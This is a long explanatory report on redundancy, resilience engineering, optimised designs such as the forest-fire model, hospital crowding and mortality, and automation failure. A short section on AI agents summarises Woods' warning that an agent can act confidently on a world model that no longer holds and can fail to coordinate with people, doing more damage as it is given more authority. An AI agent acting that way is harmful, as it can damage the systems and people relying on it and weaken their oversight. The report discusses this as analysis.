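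The calculation fails in an epidemic, because one cause makes many people ill at once. Whether spare capacity is worth keeping for such an event depends on how much people care about distant losses. ACCESS Magazine concedes that whether extra bridges and rail lines are worth their cost depends on the time horizon and the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which planners reduce the value of future benefits. Preventing a loss of $1 billion 30 years from now is worth about $550 million today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, but only about $130 million at 7 per cent.

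Defenders of redundancy also have to admit that some duplication adds no protection. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), counts 82 American federal programmes to improve teaching and 47 for employment and job training. Some legal scholars defend such overlap on grounds of reliability, since food stamps and a tax credit for low earners can each relieve poverty if the other fails. Doran thinks Congress seldom chooses overlap for that reason. Its committees have overlapping responsibilities, and each gains by creating its own programmes.

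Made of Bugs therefore recommends finding out what purpose apparent waste may serve before cutting it, which usually takes someone who knows the system well. Even such a person could have missed the value of the Bay Area's rail tunnel. Its planners had not meant it as a backup for the bridge, and before the earthquake an inspector would have found far more capacity than its passengers needed.

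## The case for building the ability to adapt

Commuters, rather than planners, made the Bay Area's rail tunnel a backup for the bridge. Supporters of resilience engineering, a field that studies how people keep systems working through surprises, think this ability to improvise deserves as much attention as any planned safeguard. They object that optimisers and defenders of redundancy both plan for failures that somebody has already imagined.

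The objection applies more to some safeguards than others. A second hydraulic line protects an aircraft against the loss of the first and little else, but an empty hospital bed is useful after a fire, a train crash or an outbreak of a new disease. Resilience engineers also value this general spare capacity, but they add that it does little good unless somebody notices trouble early and is free to use the capacity in a new way.

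The field began in the early 2000s, after several NASA accidents. One of its founders, David Woods of Ohio State University, advised the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), he distinguishes robustness, the ability to withstand known threats, from extensibility, the ability to stretch when an event exceeds what anyone planned for. He gives the example of doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing guidelines called for an aggressive response to low blood oxygen, but doctors learned that this could be excessive and worked out better treatment through an informal network they set up themselves. Woods calls such an event a model surprise because, unlike an event that is merely rare, it contradicts the assumptions behind the plan.

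### Two assumptions and ten propositions

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, published in 2018, assumes that resources are finite and that the world keeps changing. Finite resources limit the range of demands that any unit (a person, team, machine or organisation) can handle, and a changing world will produce some demands outside that range. A brittle unit then collapses, but one with graceful extensibility keeps working by finding new resources, methods, helpers or priorities. According to *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), Woods formed the term by combining graceful degradation with software extensibility, the practice of designing programs so that programmers can add to them later.

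In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods proposes that managers watch the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining capacity with current and approaching demands. Suppose an emergency department has 30 places and 20 patients, and every 15 minutes four more patients arrive than leave. The department will be full in less than 40 minutes. If calling in staff and opening another room takes an hour, it is already in trouble, even though a third of its places are empty. Fire commanders keep a crew in reserve for a similar reason, because by the time they are certain they need more crews, it is too late to request them.

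The first three of Woods's ten propositions are that every unit's capacity to adapt is finite, that events will keep exceeding it, and that every unit therefore needs a way to extend it when demand threatens to use it up. If trouble grows faster than a unit can respond, the unit runs out of responses, which Woods calls decompensation.

The next three propositions concern networks. No unit can have enough capacity alone. Its neighbours can add to its capacity or reduce it, and they change the pressures on it as they pursue their own goals. After a major accident, for instance, an emergency department needs staff, space and diagnostic help from the rest of the hospital. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, argues that such help depends on reciprocity, in which one unit gives up some of its limited time and staff now and trusts that others will do the same for it later. Without reciprocity,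 units may work at cross-purposes, as when units in a crowded hospital hide empty beds from one another.

The last four propositions describe limits that units have to work around:

- A unit performs differently near saturation than far from it. It needs one kind of capacity for ordinary work and another for stretching, and resources spent on one are not available for the other.
- Every unit acts from a local position, and no position in the network is best.
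- Any viewpoint reveals some things and hides others, so units have to compare what they see.
- A unit's picture of its own capacity, and of other units' capacity, is always partly wrong and needs constant correction.

Organisations that neglect this correction get stuck in outdated approaches. Woods gives the example of NASA before the loss of Columbia, when people under pressure to keep flying discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. The proposition about two kinds of capacity restates the conflict between routine and failure performance, but Woods treats this conflict as a law for every adaptive system rather than a feature of some designs.

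### Extending capacity after the Formosa explosion

On 27 June 2015, cornstarch powder exploded at a water park party in New Taipei City, Taiwan. The explosion injured 499 people, most of them seriously burned, and they reached 36 hospitals within six hours. *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the response at four of the hospitals from admission logs and interviews with 34 people.

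Taipei Hospital had no burn specialists and had never handled an incident with more than 15 patients. Its vice president saw an early news report while away from the hospital and began mobilising emergency and surgical managers before any burn victims arrived. The head of surgery took charge of their care, a nurse fetched extra burn ointment from intensive care, and allied hospitals sent supplies. Chuang, Woods and colleagues report in *Coping With a Mass Casualty* (2019) that the hospital treated 30 victims for more than five hours alongside 35 other patients, and used its staff and rooms differently from how it had practised.

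Mackay Memorial Hospital was closer to the explosion and had no clear news of it when the first victims arrived. Its emergency department already had 43 patients for 32 places, and about two hours later it had 88. Staff opened meeting rooms and shower rooms so that people with milder burns could rinse their own wounds. An emergency physician asked other doctors to leave less urgent work and help insert breathing tubes.

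Under planned graceful degradation, managers would have ranked the hospital's functions in advance and dropped them in that order as demand grew, perhaps postponing routine operations first and protecting resuscitation to the end. Extending capacity instead means using people, rooms and supplies that the plan had assigned to something else. The Taiwanese hospitals did both. They put off paperwork and discharged lower-risk patients, but they also turned a shower room into a treatment area, which a planned list of cuts would not have led them to do.

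The improvisation caused problems. Staff created duplicate patient records, missed some patients, and could not produce a complete list of casualties. At Mackay Memorial, putting off ointment treatment led to a shortage of ointment later.

Fifteen of the 499 victims died, remarkably few by international standards, but the study cannot show how many lives the improvisation saved. Deaths may also have been low because the victims were young, at 23 on average, and many hospitals shared the load. Ordinary slack probably helped too. Shuang Ho Hospital, which had the most emergency space of the four hospitals, was overloaded for half an hour at most and could follow more of its standard procedures. But it received only 13 victims, and they arrived slowly.

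### Why people skip checks

People also adapt on ordinary days, usually to save time. Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in which people and organisations always have to divide their resources between preparing an activity and doing it. They cannot maximise efficiency and thoroughness at once, and the activity will fail without some minimum of each.

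Suppose a two-minute check finds a problem once in 500 times. Somebody who skips it saves nearly 17 hours for each problem missed, and 499 times out of 500 the work turns out just as well. Colleagues may regard this habit as efficient, but an investigator will probably call it an error when the problem does occur.

Hollnagel concludes that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, so an organisation cannot become safe just by eliminating errors. Woods argues that if managers answer every accident by demanding stricter compliance, staff become less willing to use their initiative when the rules do not fit. Managers can easily miss this loss, because people who adapt well make difficult work look easy.

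The trade-off explains why shortcuts are normal, but it is little help in deciding which ones to allow. Before an accident, a shortcut that keeps a hospital running may look the same as one that, in Rasmussen's boundary model, moves the hospital closer to losing control. The principle can also explain any result after the event, because delays can be put down to too much thoroughness and failures to too much efficiency.

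### A test on the railways

The first empirical test of Woods's theory examined the V250, a high-speed train for the route between Amsterdam and Brussels. After more than a decade of preparation, the train entered service on 9 December 2012. On 17 January 2013 the operators withdrew the whole fleet because one train had lost a base plate after ice formed on it and others kept having faults.

The researchers divided the ten propositions into 24 patterns and looked for each in reports, videos and internal memos, including material from a parliamentary inquiry. They compared the patterns with 176 coded items and found 21 of the 24. For example, the main contractor did not share everything it knew about defects, and rigid contracts made it hard for the companies and governments involved to change their plans. Problems then grew faster than anyone could agree on solutions.

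The three patterns they did not find are among the theory's most distinctive ideas. These are capacity for manoeuvre, Woods's term for how much of its range a unit has used and how much remains; a way of calculating risk from that quantity; and the distinction between capacity for ordinary work and capacity for stretching. Many of the 21 matches are much less surprising. Limited capacity and partners with conflicting goals would probably turn up in any large project that went wrong.

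The test had other weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledged. They studied a single case, chosen because it had failed, and did not compare the theory with a rival. One person did all the coding. Landau's defence of duplication offers a simpler explanation for much of the passengers' trouble, which is that the existing Benelux train service ended when the V250 began and nobody had prepared a fallback.

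### AI agents

In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (December 2025) applies these ideas to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Woods warns that an agent can act correctly according to its model of the world when the world no longer matches that model. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger in literal-minded machines in 1950. The danger grows as people give agents more authority, because a more capable agent can do more damage by acting on a mistaken model.

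Agents may also fail to coordinate with people and other software. Woods cites a study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-examined 18 aviation incidents and accidents and found that one automated system could compensate for another's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state, making it even harder for the crew to recover. Connections that the crew could not see could also expose supposedly redundant systems to common-cause failure.

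Woods wants designers to test how well people and agents coordinate when an event disrupts their work, and to show people what each agent is about to do. He also wants agents to adapt before they reach saturation. For example, an agent that checks applications could ask for help when they start arriving faster than it can check them, rather than when the backlog is unmanageable.

The aviation study is useful evidence about connected automation, but it concerns flight decks rather than AI agents. It also covers only flights on which something went wrong, so it cannot show how often automated systems corrected one another's faults without incident. The theory allows for adaptation by software as well as people, because its propositions apply to any unit, although in 2018 Woods called catching breakdowns outside the plan a fundamentally human capability. Tests are needed to show how well particular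 agents cope with surprises.

### Measurement and cost

Woods's assumptions are so hard to deny that the theory risks fitting every outcome. A supporter can say that a hospital that copes with a disaster had graceful extensibility and that one that collapses lacked it. Woods makes this circularity worse by defining brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation.

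Researchers could avoid this circular reasoning by rating organisations before a crisis and predicting which would cope. The proposition about two kinds of capacity suggests that, if two hospitals are otherwise alike, the one that has cut more for routine efficiency should do worse when something unexpected happens. If the hospitals with deeper cuts regularly did just as well, the proposition would be wrong.

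A system's ability to adapt is difficult to rate in advance. Chuang and colleagues calculated how quickly each emergency department filled up. Mackay Memorial gained five patients every 15 minutes and Taipei Hospital gained three. These figures measure the load in hindsight, not how much more the staff could have handled. Woods points to a working demonstration in flight control, where capacity is easier to measure because engineers know how far a control surface can move. A hospital's capacity has no such fixed limit and may depend on chance, such as whether a vice president sees the news.

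Other researchers have noticed the gap. *Continuous Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems of Systems* (2025) criticises earlier work for often leaving graceful extensibility implicit in ideas such as organisational culture, and *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) finds basic shortcomings in how the wider field defines and quantifies resilience. Drills can provide some evidence, but they only include surprises that their designers have imagined.

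Without a measure, managers cannot use the theory to decide how much to spend. In the Increment interview, Woods advises balancing short-run optimality against investment in graceful extensibility but does not say how much to invest. An optimiser can fairly reply that a reserve team needs a budget. Woods also argues that people tend to overestimate what their systems can withstand. If he is right, managers should keep more in reserve than they estimate they need.

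Some adaptive capacity costs little because it depends more on initiative than on money. At Mackay Memorial, a young doctor from outside the emergency department foresaw that burn ointment would run out and asked suppliers for an urgent delivery. Relying on staff to improvise for months puts a much greater strain on them, even if that strain does not appear in a budget. The emergency departments in Taiwan were overloaded for no more than about five hours, but during the pandemic the constant need for short-term adaptations left front-line staff physically and emotionally exhausted, according to *The rise of resilient healthcare research during COVID-19*, a review of empirical studies.

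## How much performance does robustness cost?

A reserve team needs a budget whichever of the three views is right, and the case for funding it depends on how much output the system gives up. An optimiser has good reason to go without most protection against disaster if it takes a tenth of the system's output, but hardly anyone would refuse it at half a per cent. We can calculate the loss exactly in a mathematical model of a forest. We can estimate it only roughly from hospital records, but they involve real people under pressure.

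### A forest planted for one spark

The forest model comes from Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000). Carlson, a physicist, and Doyle, a control engineer, wanted to explain why carefully designed systems cope so well with the problems their designers expected and so badly with others.

The model forest is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which holds a tree or stands empty. A single spark lands on one cell. If the cell holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells; otherwise nothing burns. The yield is the share of cells that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land. The forester does not know where the spark will land but knows the odds for each cell, perhaps from past fires. In the main example, sparks are most likely in one corner and quickly become rarer away from it.

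With random planting, yield rises until trees fill roughly 59 per cent of the cells. Beyond that density, the trees link up into a cluster that stretches across the forest, so one spark can burn most of them.

A forester who chooses the position of every tree can do much better. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always in the cell that raised the expected yield most. This produced compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks of empty cells, with yields above 0.9. They use the term "highly optimized tolerance" for a state in which a design gives high output and tolerates the hazards it was planned for.

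### The best size for a patch

Firebreaks save trees but take up land that could hold more of them. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found the best compromise by treating the forest as a continuous area instead of a grid. If the whole forest has an area of one, the formula needs five symbols:

- *s* is the area of the patch around a given point.
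- *p* is the density of sparks at that point, meaning the chance that the spark lands nearby, per unit of area.
- *a* is the yield lost for each unit length of firebreak.
- *g* is a number close to 1 that depends on the shape of the patches.
- *d* is the number of dimensions, which is two for a forest.

Each unit of forest area brings two costs. The expected loss to fire is *ps*, because a spark arrives with probability *p* and burns a patch of size *s*. The other cost is land for firebreaks. A square patch has four sides of length √*s* but shares each with a neighbour, so it accounts for a length of 2√*s*. The firebreak therefore costs 2*ag*√*s* for the patch, or 2*ag*/√*s* per unit of area. The total is

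*ps* + 2*ag*/√*s*.

Larger patches raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest where a slight change in *s* makes no difference to it, which means that *p* − *ag*/*s*^(3/2) = 0, or *s* = [*ag*/*p*]^(2/3). In *d* dimensions the firebreak term becomes *agd*/*s*^(1/*d*), and the same step gives

*s* = [*ag*/*p*]^(*d*/(*d*+1)).

Since *p* is in the denominator, the best patches are larger where sparks are rarer. In a district where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patch is 100 times larger. A firebreak there would save many trees if a fire came, but it would do more good on average in a district where fires are common.

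This way of placing firebreaks also determines how often large fires occur. Suppose the density of sparks falls away from its peak as a bell curve in both directions. If the forest is divided into bands, with the density halving from one band to the next, each band has the same area, so the chance that the spark lands in a band is proportional to the density there. By the formula, patches where the density is *p* have a size proportional to *p*^(−2/3), so the chance of a fire of size *s* or more is proportional to *s*^(−3/2).

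This is a power law, in which the chance of an event falls by the same factor each time its size is multiplied by ten. Here the factor is about 32. On a bell curve, the chance falls much faster at large sizes, so extreme events practically never happen. The fires in this forest do not follow a bell curve, even though the sparks do, because the forester left the biggest patches in the districts where a fire seemed least likely.

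Real forest fires have an even heavier tail. Newman and colleagues note that a fire ten times larger is only about three times rarer. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle say they know of no clear case that fits the continuous formula, although a related model with a fixed budget for barriers agrees well with records of wildfires and power cuts. The formula therefore explains why optimisation leaves room for rare, large losses better than it predicts how often they will occur.

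### Gaps in the firebreak and sparks in the wrong place

The planned forest is very sensitive to mistakes. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire can cross it and burn the next patch as well. One extra tree in a random forest makes almost no difference to the pattern of fires.

A mistake about the odds can be worse. Carlson and Doyle report that if the forester plans for a bell curve but the spark is actually equally likely to land anywhere, larger fires are more common than smaller ones. Such a spark is more likely to hit a large patch than a small one, and the large patches are the ones the forester thought safe. In the example above, a spark in the supposedly quiet district burns 100 times as much forest as one in the risky district. By contrast, the pattern of fires in a random forest does not depend on where sparks are likely.

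Under the expected conditions, the planned forest still outperforms the random one, with much smaller fires on average even though it holds more trees. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, count this "robust yet fragile" behaviour among the most important features of complex systems. One of their examples in the earlier paper is the internet, which keeps working when a router fails but is extremely sensitive to bugs in network software.

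Engineers often deal with this fragility by accepting less than peak performance. The forester plants fewer trees and, in the riskiest corner, spaces them singly in a checkerboard pattern. Carlson and Doyle accept that this lowers the yield somewhat. They also warn that their model does not represent any specific system and has little to do with managing real forests.

### Cutting off the largest fires

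Newman and colleagues think maximum yield is a bad target even if every firebreak is perfect and the assumed odds are correct, because the power law makes ruinous fires too common. They compare it to a gambler who always bets to maximise the total expected return and is certain to go broke eventually, whereas one who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin.

Their forester therefore maximises the average of a utility function, a score that gives large losses extra weight:

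*u*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^*α*/*α*.

Here *s* is the share of the forest that burns and *α* sets the forester's attitude to risk. At *α* = 1, the forester cares only about average yield, so losing half the forest is five times as bad as losing a tenth. At lower values that ratio rises, and at any value below zero losing the entire forest is infinitely bad. The simulations used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with a bell-curve distribution of sparks.

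| *α* | How many times worse it is to lose half the forest than a tenth | Mean yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.904 |
| −3 | 19 | 0.900 |
| −5 | 45 | 0.888 |

Even the most cautious forester in the table gives up less than 2 per cent of the average yield, and in return no longer risks losing everything. This is still optimisation, and the break-even rule also allows extra weight for large losses, so choosing the cautious design is consistent with optimising.

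Robustness reduces performance only slightly, partly because yield changes slowly near its maximum. In the two-dimensional formula, making every patch a fifth smaller than the best size raises the combined loss to fires and firebreaks by only about 1 per cent, and making every patch half the best size raises it by 11 per cent. With a yield of about 0.9, that combined loss is roughly a tenth of the forest, so even halving the patches would sacrifice only about another hundredth. Wherever performance has a smooth peak, the final stage of tuning brings little benefit, and a designer can usually forgo it.

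But the model understates the cost of protection. A firebreak across a grid with *N* cells on each side uses *N* of the *N*² cells, or 1/*N* of the land. That is about 3 per cent when *N* is 32, 0.8 per cent when *N* is 128 and almost nothing on a very large grid. Manning and colleagues call this a flaw because the forester could eliminate practically all fires on a large enough grid at minimal cost, whereas real firebreaks are expensive to cut and maintain. Newman and colleagues say in a note that caution could cost more in other models, or in their own if firebreaks were expensive.

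They also did not test whether the cautious forest copes better with gaps and misplaced sparks. They conjecture that it does, because its largest patches are smaller, so a fire that leaks into a second patch or starts in an unexpected place has less to burn. The argument is plausible, but resilience engineers care most about these failures, and the yields in the table all assume that the forester knew the odds.

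### Prices outside the forest

In operations research, the "price of robustness" is the performance a planner gives up for protection. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on delivering humanitarian aid, compares plans that send most supplies down the shortest shared route with plans that spread them over several routes. Spreading supplies often delays completion only slightly, but the delay is substantial in some networks, so the tutorial recommends calculating the loss each time.

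Performance losses also tend to grow as a planner asks for more protection. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) models where to place assets under threat from an adversary. Getting most of the improvement in the worst case meant giving up 2.1 per cent of placement quality, while the most cautious placement gave up 10.7 per cent. The early steps, which lose little quality, move assets away from the most crowded valuable sites. Later steps give up good sites for very little extra protection.

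Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce performance. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives mathematical evidence that a network with linear dynamics, where effects are proportional to their causes, cannot be both as robust as possible to changes in its connections and as efficient as possible at responding to signals. *Networked buffering* (2009) simulated genetic systems and found that about half of their robustness to the loss of a gene came from adjustments spread across many other parts. It questions whether there is any simple trade-off between robustness and efficient use of resources.

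Both could be right, since a badly arranged system can gain performance and robustness at once. If adding a safeguard barely reduces performance, the original design may have been poor.

### A tipping point in hospitals

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, examined whether too little slack in hospitals leads to more deaths. They used records from 2004 and 2005 for 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. Every patient had one of six conditions with a high risk of death: a heart attack, heart failure, bleeding in the gut, a hip replacement after a fracture, pneumonia or a stroke.

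The researchers followed each patient for up to seven days after the day of admission and estimated the chance of death on each day. They measured crowding by the highest midnight occupancy the patient had experienced so far, because harm done on a crowded night may not cause death until later. Official bed numbers were unreliable, so they defined a department's capacity as the largest number of patients it held on any night. They adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, the time of year, the day of the week and lasting differences between departments. They modelled the relationship between occupancy and the risk of death as two straight lines that met at a point estimated from the data.

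The tipping point was an occupancy of 92.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 88.9 to 96.0). Occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths below that level, but the risk rose steeply above it. About 17 per cent of the patients experienced occupancy above the tipping point, and 541 of them died. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that 78 of these deaths, about one in seven, would not have happened if occupancy had never passed the tipping point. That is about one in 55 of the 4,247 deaths in the whole sample.

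They attribute the bend to a department's reserves. Managers call in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, while doctors and nurses work longer hours and concentrate on the sickest patients. While these reserves last, less urgent care suffers but deaths do not rise, so the department degrades gracefully. When the reserves run out, staff cut corners even with very ill patients, and stress causes more mistakes. Delays in the queueing formula grow with every extra patient, but deaths in this account stay level and then climb, so a manager who watches only deaths gets little warning.

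Kuntz and colleagues found almost the same tipping point after correcting, in two ways, for the possibility that doctors send healthier patients home early when beds are short. Such discharges would leave sicker patients behind and make crowding look more dangerous than it is. But they had no daily staffing figures, so they could not separate the effect of full beds from that of too few nurses.

Later studies mostly support the link between crowding and deaths but cast doubt on a single threshold. Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, examined 1.15 million cases in 102 Swiss hospitals. They compared each hospital's busiest days, roughly the top 15 per cent, with the rest of its year. Each additional busy day raised a patient's odds of death by 2 per cent. The occupancy level that counted as busy ranged from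 42 per cent in one small hospital to 96 per cent in one university hospital. Sharma and colleagues chose the 15 per cent cut-off rather than estimating each hospital's tipping point, so their figures do not show where it lies, but the wide range makes it hard to believe that a threshold of 92.5 per cent is right for every hospital.

Studies of intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic differ on how survival changed as beds filled. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* found that survival held steady until about 70 per cent of intensive care beds were full, then fell from 81.0 per cent to 78.2 per cent as occupancy rose to 80 per cent. In England, *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* found that the risk of death rose gradually with occupancy, without a clear threshold. Compared with patients admitted at moderate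 occupancy, the odds of death were 17 per cent lower when fewer than 45 per cent of ventilator beds were full and 23 per cent higher when more than 85 per cent were.

The least favourable evidence comes from ordinary English hospitals between 2010 and 2018. In *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality*, Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani (2022) found that bed occupancy five percentage points higher was associated with 1.1 per cent more deaths overall. This association came mainly from differences between hospitals, so fuller hospitals may have other problems that raise their death rates. The researchers found no link between occupancy and deaths from heart attacks, strokes or hip fractures, three conditions also in the German sample. They used yearly figures, which can hide a few dangerous nights in an otherwise normal year.

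All these studies were observational. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* notes that nobody has conducted a prospective controlled study of occupancy, although studies have repeatedly linked the highest occupancy levels to harm.

### Paying for staff only on bad days

If crowding does no harm below the tipping point, extra staff save lives only on days above it. Kuntz and colleagues therefore compared two ways of adding 1 per cent to the capacity of the German departments. In the fixed version, the hospitals pay for the new beds and for doctors and nurses to staff them all year. In the flexible version, they pay for the beds and equipment all year but bring in the extra doctors and nurses only when occupancy passes the tipping point, which happened on 4 per cent of days.

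| | Fixed staffing | Flexible staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €30.4 million | €17.4 million |
| Lives saved per year | 22 | 22 |
| Cost per life saved | €1.37 million | €0.79 million |

The flexible staffing scheme costs 42.7 per cent less for the same predicted effect. Sharing beds between hospitals less than about 30 kilometres apart could have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths, though this estimate leaves out the cost of moving patients. Both results come from running the model with lower occupancy, and nobody tried either scheme in practice. The saving on staff also depends on having qualified people available at short notice whenever a department fills up.

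Temporary nurses may not be available when a ward is short. *Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021) simulated nurse staffing with data from 81 wards in three English hospitals. It compared a low roster, set at 80 per cent of average demand, with a standard roster that met average demand and a high roster that would meet demand on 90 per cent of days. When a ward was short, the simulated hospital moved nurses from quieter wards and then tried to hire temporary ones. At the hospital that supplied the figures, fewer than half of requests for temporary nurses succeeded.

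The low roster saved money mainly by leaving shifts short of nurses, and longer patient stays cancelled much of the saving. When temporary nurses were as scarce as in practice, moving from the low roster to the standard one cost £13,117 per life saved, and moving from the standard roster to the high one cost £8,653. When temporary nurses were unlimited, the high roster cost only £3,693 per life saved, because hiring temporary nurses used up most of the money that a smaller roster saved.

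These results contradict the German ones less directly than they seem to, because Kuntz and colleagues added flexible staff to a department's normal team, while Griffiths and colleagues tested replacing part of the normal team with flexible staff. An on-call reserve may be a cheap way to supplement adequate regular staffing but a poor substitute for it.

The cost of saving a life differs by a factor of about a hundred between the two studies, probably in large part because the researchers counted different things. The German figure includes the cost of buildings, equipment and doctors, but only the lives saved among patients with the six conditions. The English figure includes only the cost of nurses, minus the savings from shorter stays, and covers all general patients. A manager could cite one study to argue that slack is expensive or the other to argue that it is cheap, so any claim about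 the cost of robustness needs to list the costs and benefits it includes.

### From wards to control rooms

Neither the forest model nor the hospital studies include a failure of automation, so they cannot show how much routine performance a team of people and machines must give up to be ready for one. The forest model also leaves out people once the forester has finished planting. A firebreak works equally well however long ago the last fire was, but a controller who has not separated aircraft by hand for ten years may be badly out of practice. The trees also cannot respond to a fire, unlike the staff at Mackay Memorial, who turned shower rooms into treatment areas.

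Hospital staff are closer to the people in a control room, because they have to absorb whatever load arrives. If the German estimate of 92.5 per cent is right, a department that is 80 per cent full can take about 16 per cent more patients before deaths begin to rise, while one that is 90 per cent full can take less than 3 per cent more. Similarly, when software stops and its work falls on the people beside it, how well they manage probably depends on how busy they already were. But an air traffic manager cannot use the hospital figure to work out the controllers' limit. Even in hospitals, as *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices* points out, occupancy is an imperfect guide to workload, because it ignores how ill the patients are and how quickly they come and go.

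Managers also need a signal for when to call in flexible staff. A hospital can count its patients every night, but when software gives wrong answers, the apparent workload may not change, so nobody knows that the reserve is needed. Overload can hide trouble too. *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain* explains that general wards, unlike intensive care units, depend on staff to check patients by hand at intervals. Overloaded staff miss some of these checks, and with them the first signs that a patient is getting worse.

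## Does more automation make its failures worse?

Psychologists study what happens when software stops by giving people machines that do more or less of a task, then switching the machines off. Many expect a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. They predict that more automation will improve routine performance and reduce workload, but that when the machine fails, people who relied on it more will understand less of the situation and do worse at the task.

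In *Absence of DOA [degree of automation] Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation makes its failures worse. They are responding to two sceptics who tested it in a nuclear power plant simulator. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that members of the group published in 2014, and researchers were still arguing about it ten years later.

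### Combining 18 experiments

The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked manual work lowest, and ranked the machines by the stages they took on and how much they did within each. This method cannot rank a machine that does all of an early stage against one that does a little of a later stage, but none of the experiments compared two such machines.

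The results were harder to combine because some experiments measured how quickly people found a fault, others scored their decisions, and few reported the size of the effect. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment from worst to best. They treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. Take every pair of conditions in an experiment. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher result, *D* the number in which it has the lower result, and *P* the number of all pairs, including ties. Then

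*τ* = (*C* − *D*)/√(*P*(*C* + *D*)).

Tau is 1 if results always rise with automation and −1 if they always fall. Suppose an experiment compares three machines, and the most automated one does worst while the other two tie. The more automated machine does worse in two of the three pairs, so tau is −2/√6, or −0.816.

Finally, the researchers averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction. In the table, *p* is the published probability of getting an average at least that far from zero if automation had no effect.

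| Measure | What it covers | Experiments | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Results on the main task while the machine works | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return to manual work | Results on the same task by hand after the machine stops completely | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload | How demanding people say the work is | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | How well people grasp the state of the system and the machine | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

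The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is convincing. Only one of the 16 experiments found that it made routine performance worse, and three found no effect. In five of nine experiments, more automation worsened people's performance when they returned to manual work. That result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which does not test for the possibility that automation helps. A two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.06, just missing the usual 5 per cent level.

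The workload result is weaker still. It is not significant even at the 10 per cent level, which is the level the published critical values correspond to. Its test statistic, −1.284 from 12 experiments, gives a *p* of about 0.11, not the published 0.056. Workload fell with automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

The result for situation awareness was barely significant at the 5 per cent level, and the experiments measured it in different ways. Some asked people about the state of the system, while others counted errors such as following a machine's wrong advice. A fall in measured situation awareness can therefore mean that people made more mistakes when the machine failed, which is close to what situation awareness was supposed to explain.

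Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If more automation makes people significantly slower after a failure, tau is the same whether they lose two seconds or two minutes.

### Where the damage starts

The most specific claim in the meta-analysis is that failures become much worse when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared machines on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual work. The proposed explanation is that people who choose the action themselves stay aware of what is going on, so they are better prepared to take over.

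The researchers concluded that designers who are seriously worried about failures should keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They also rejected the older advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because every increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

The figure of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured return to manual work, with taus of −0.816 and −1, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. Seven experiments outside those six also measured it, and their average tau is only about −0.17.

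The tau of −0.816 comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), in which 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. From time to time a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, and a red alarm came on. The student had to work out which of nine faults it was by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. The student then ordered a repair and controlled the damaged part by hand for the minute it took. As side tasks, the students also recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared, even while dealing with a fault.

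After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. One group of 14 students worked by hand throughout. The other three groups worked by hand in the first and last blocks and had an automated aid in the middle three. One aid only diagnosed the fault. Another also listed what to do about it, and the most automated one carried out the whole repair once the student approved.

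While the aids worked, all three groups using them diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, while the students working by hand diagnosed about 91 per cent correctly. The most automated aid brought the largest gains. Its users ordered the right repair in 21 seconds on average, against about 28 with either of the other aids. Oxygen was outside its target range for 103 seconds, compared with 138 for the aid that listed actions and 143 for the one that only diagnosed.

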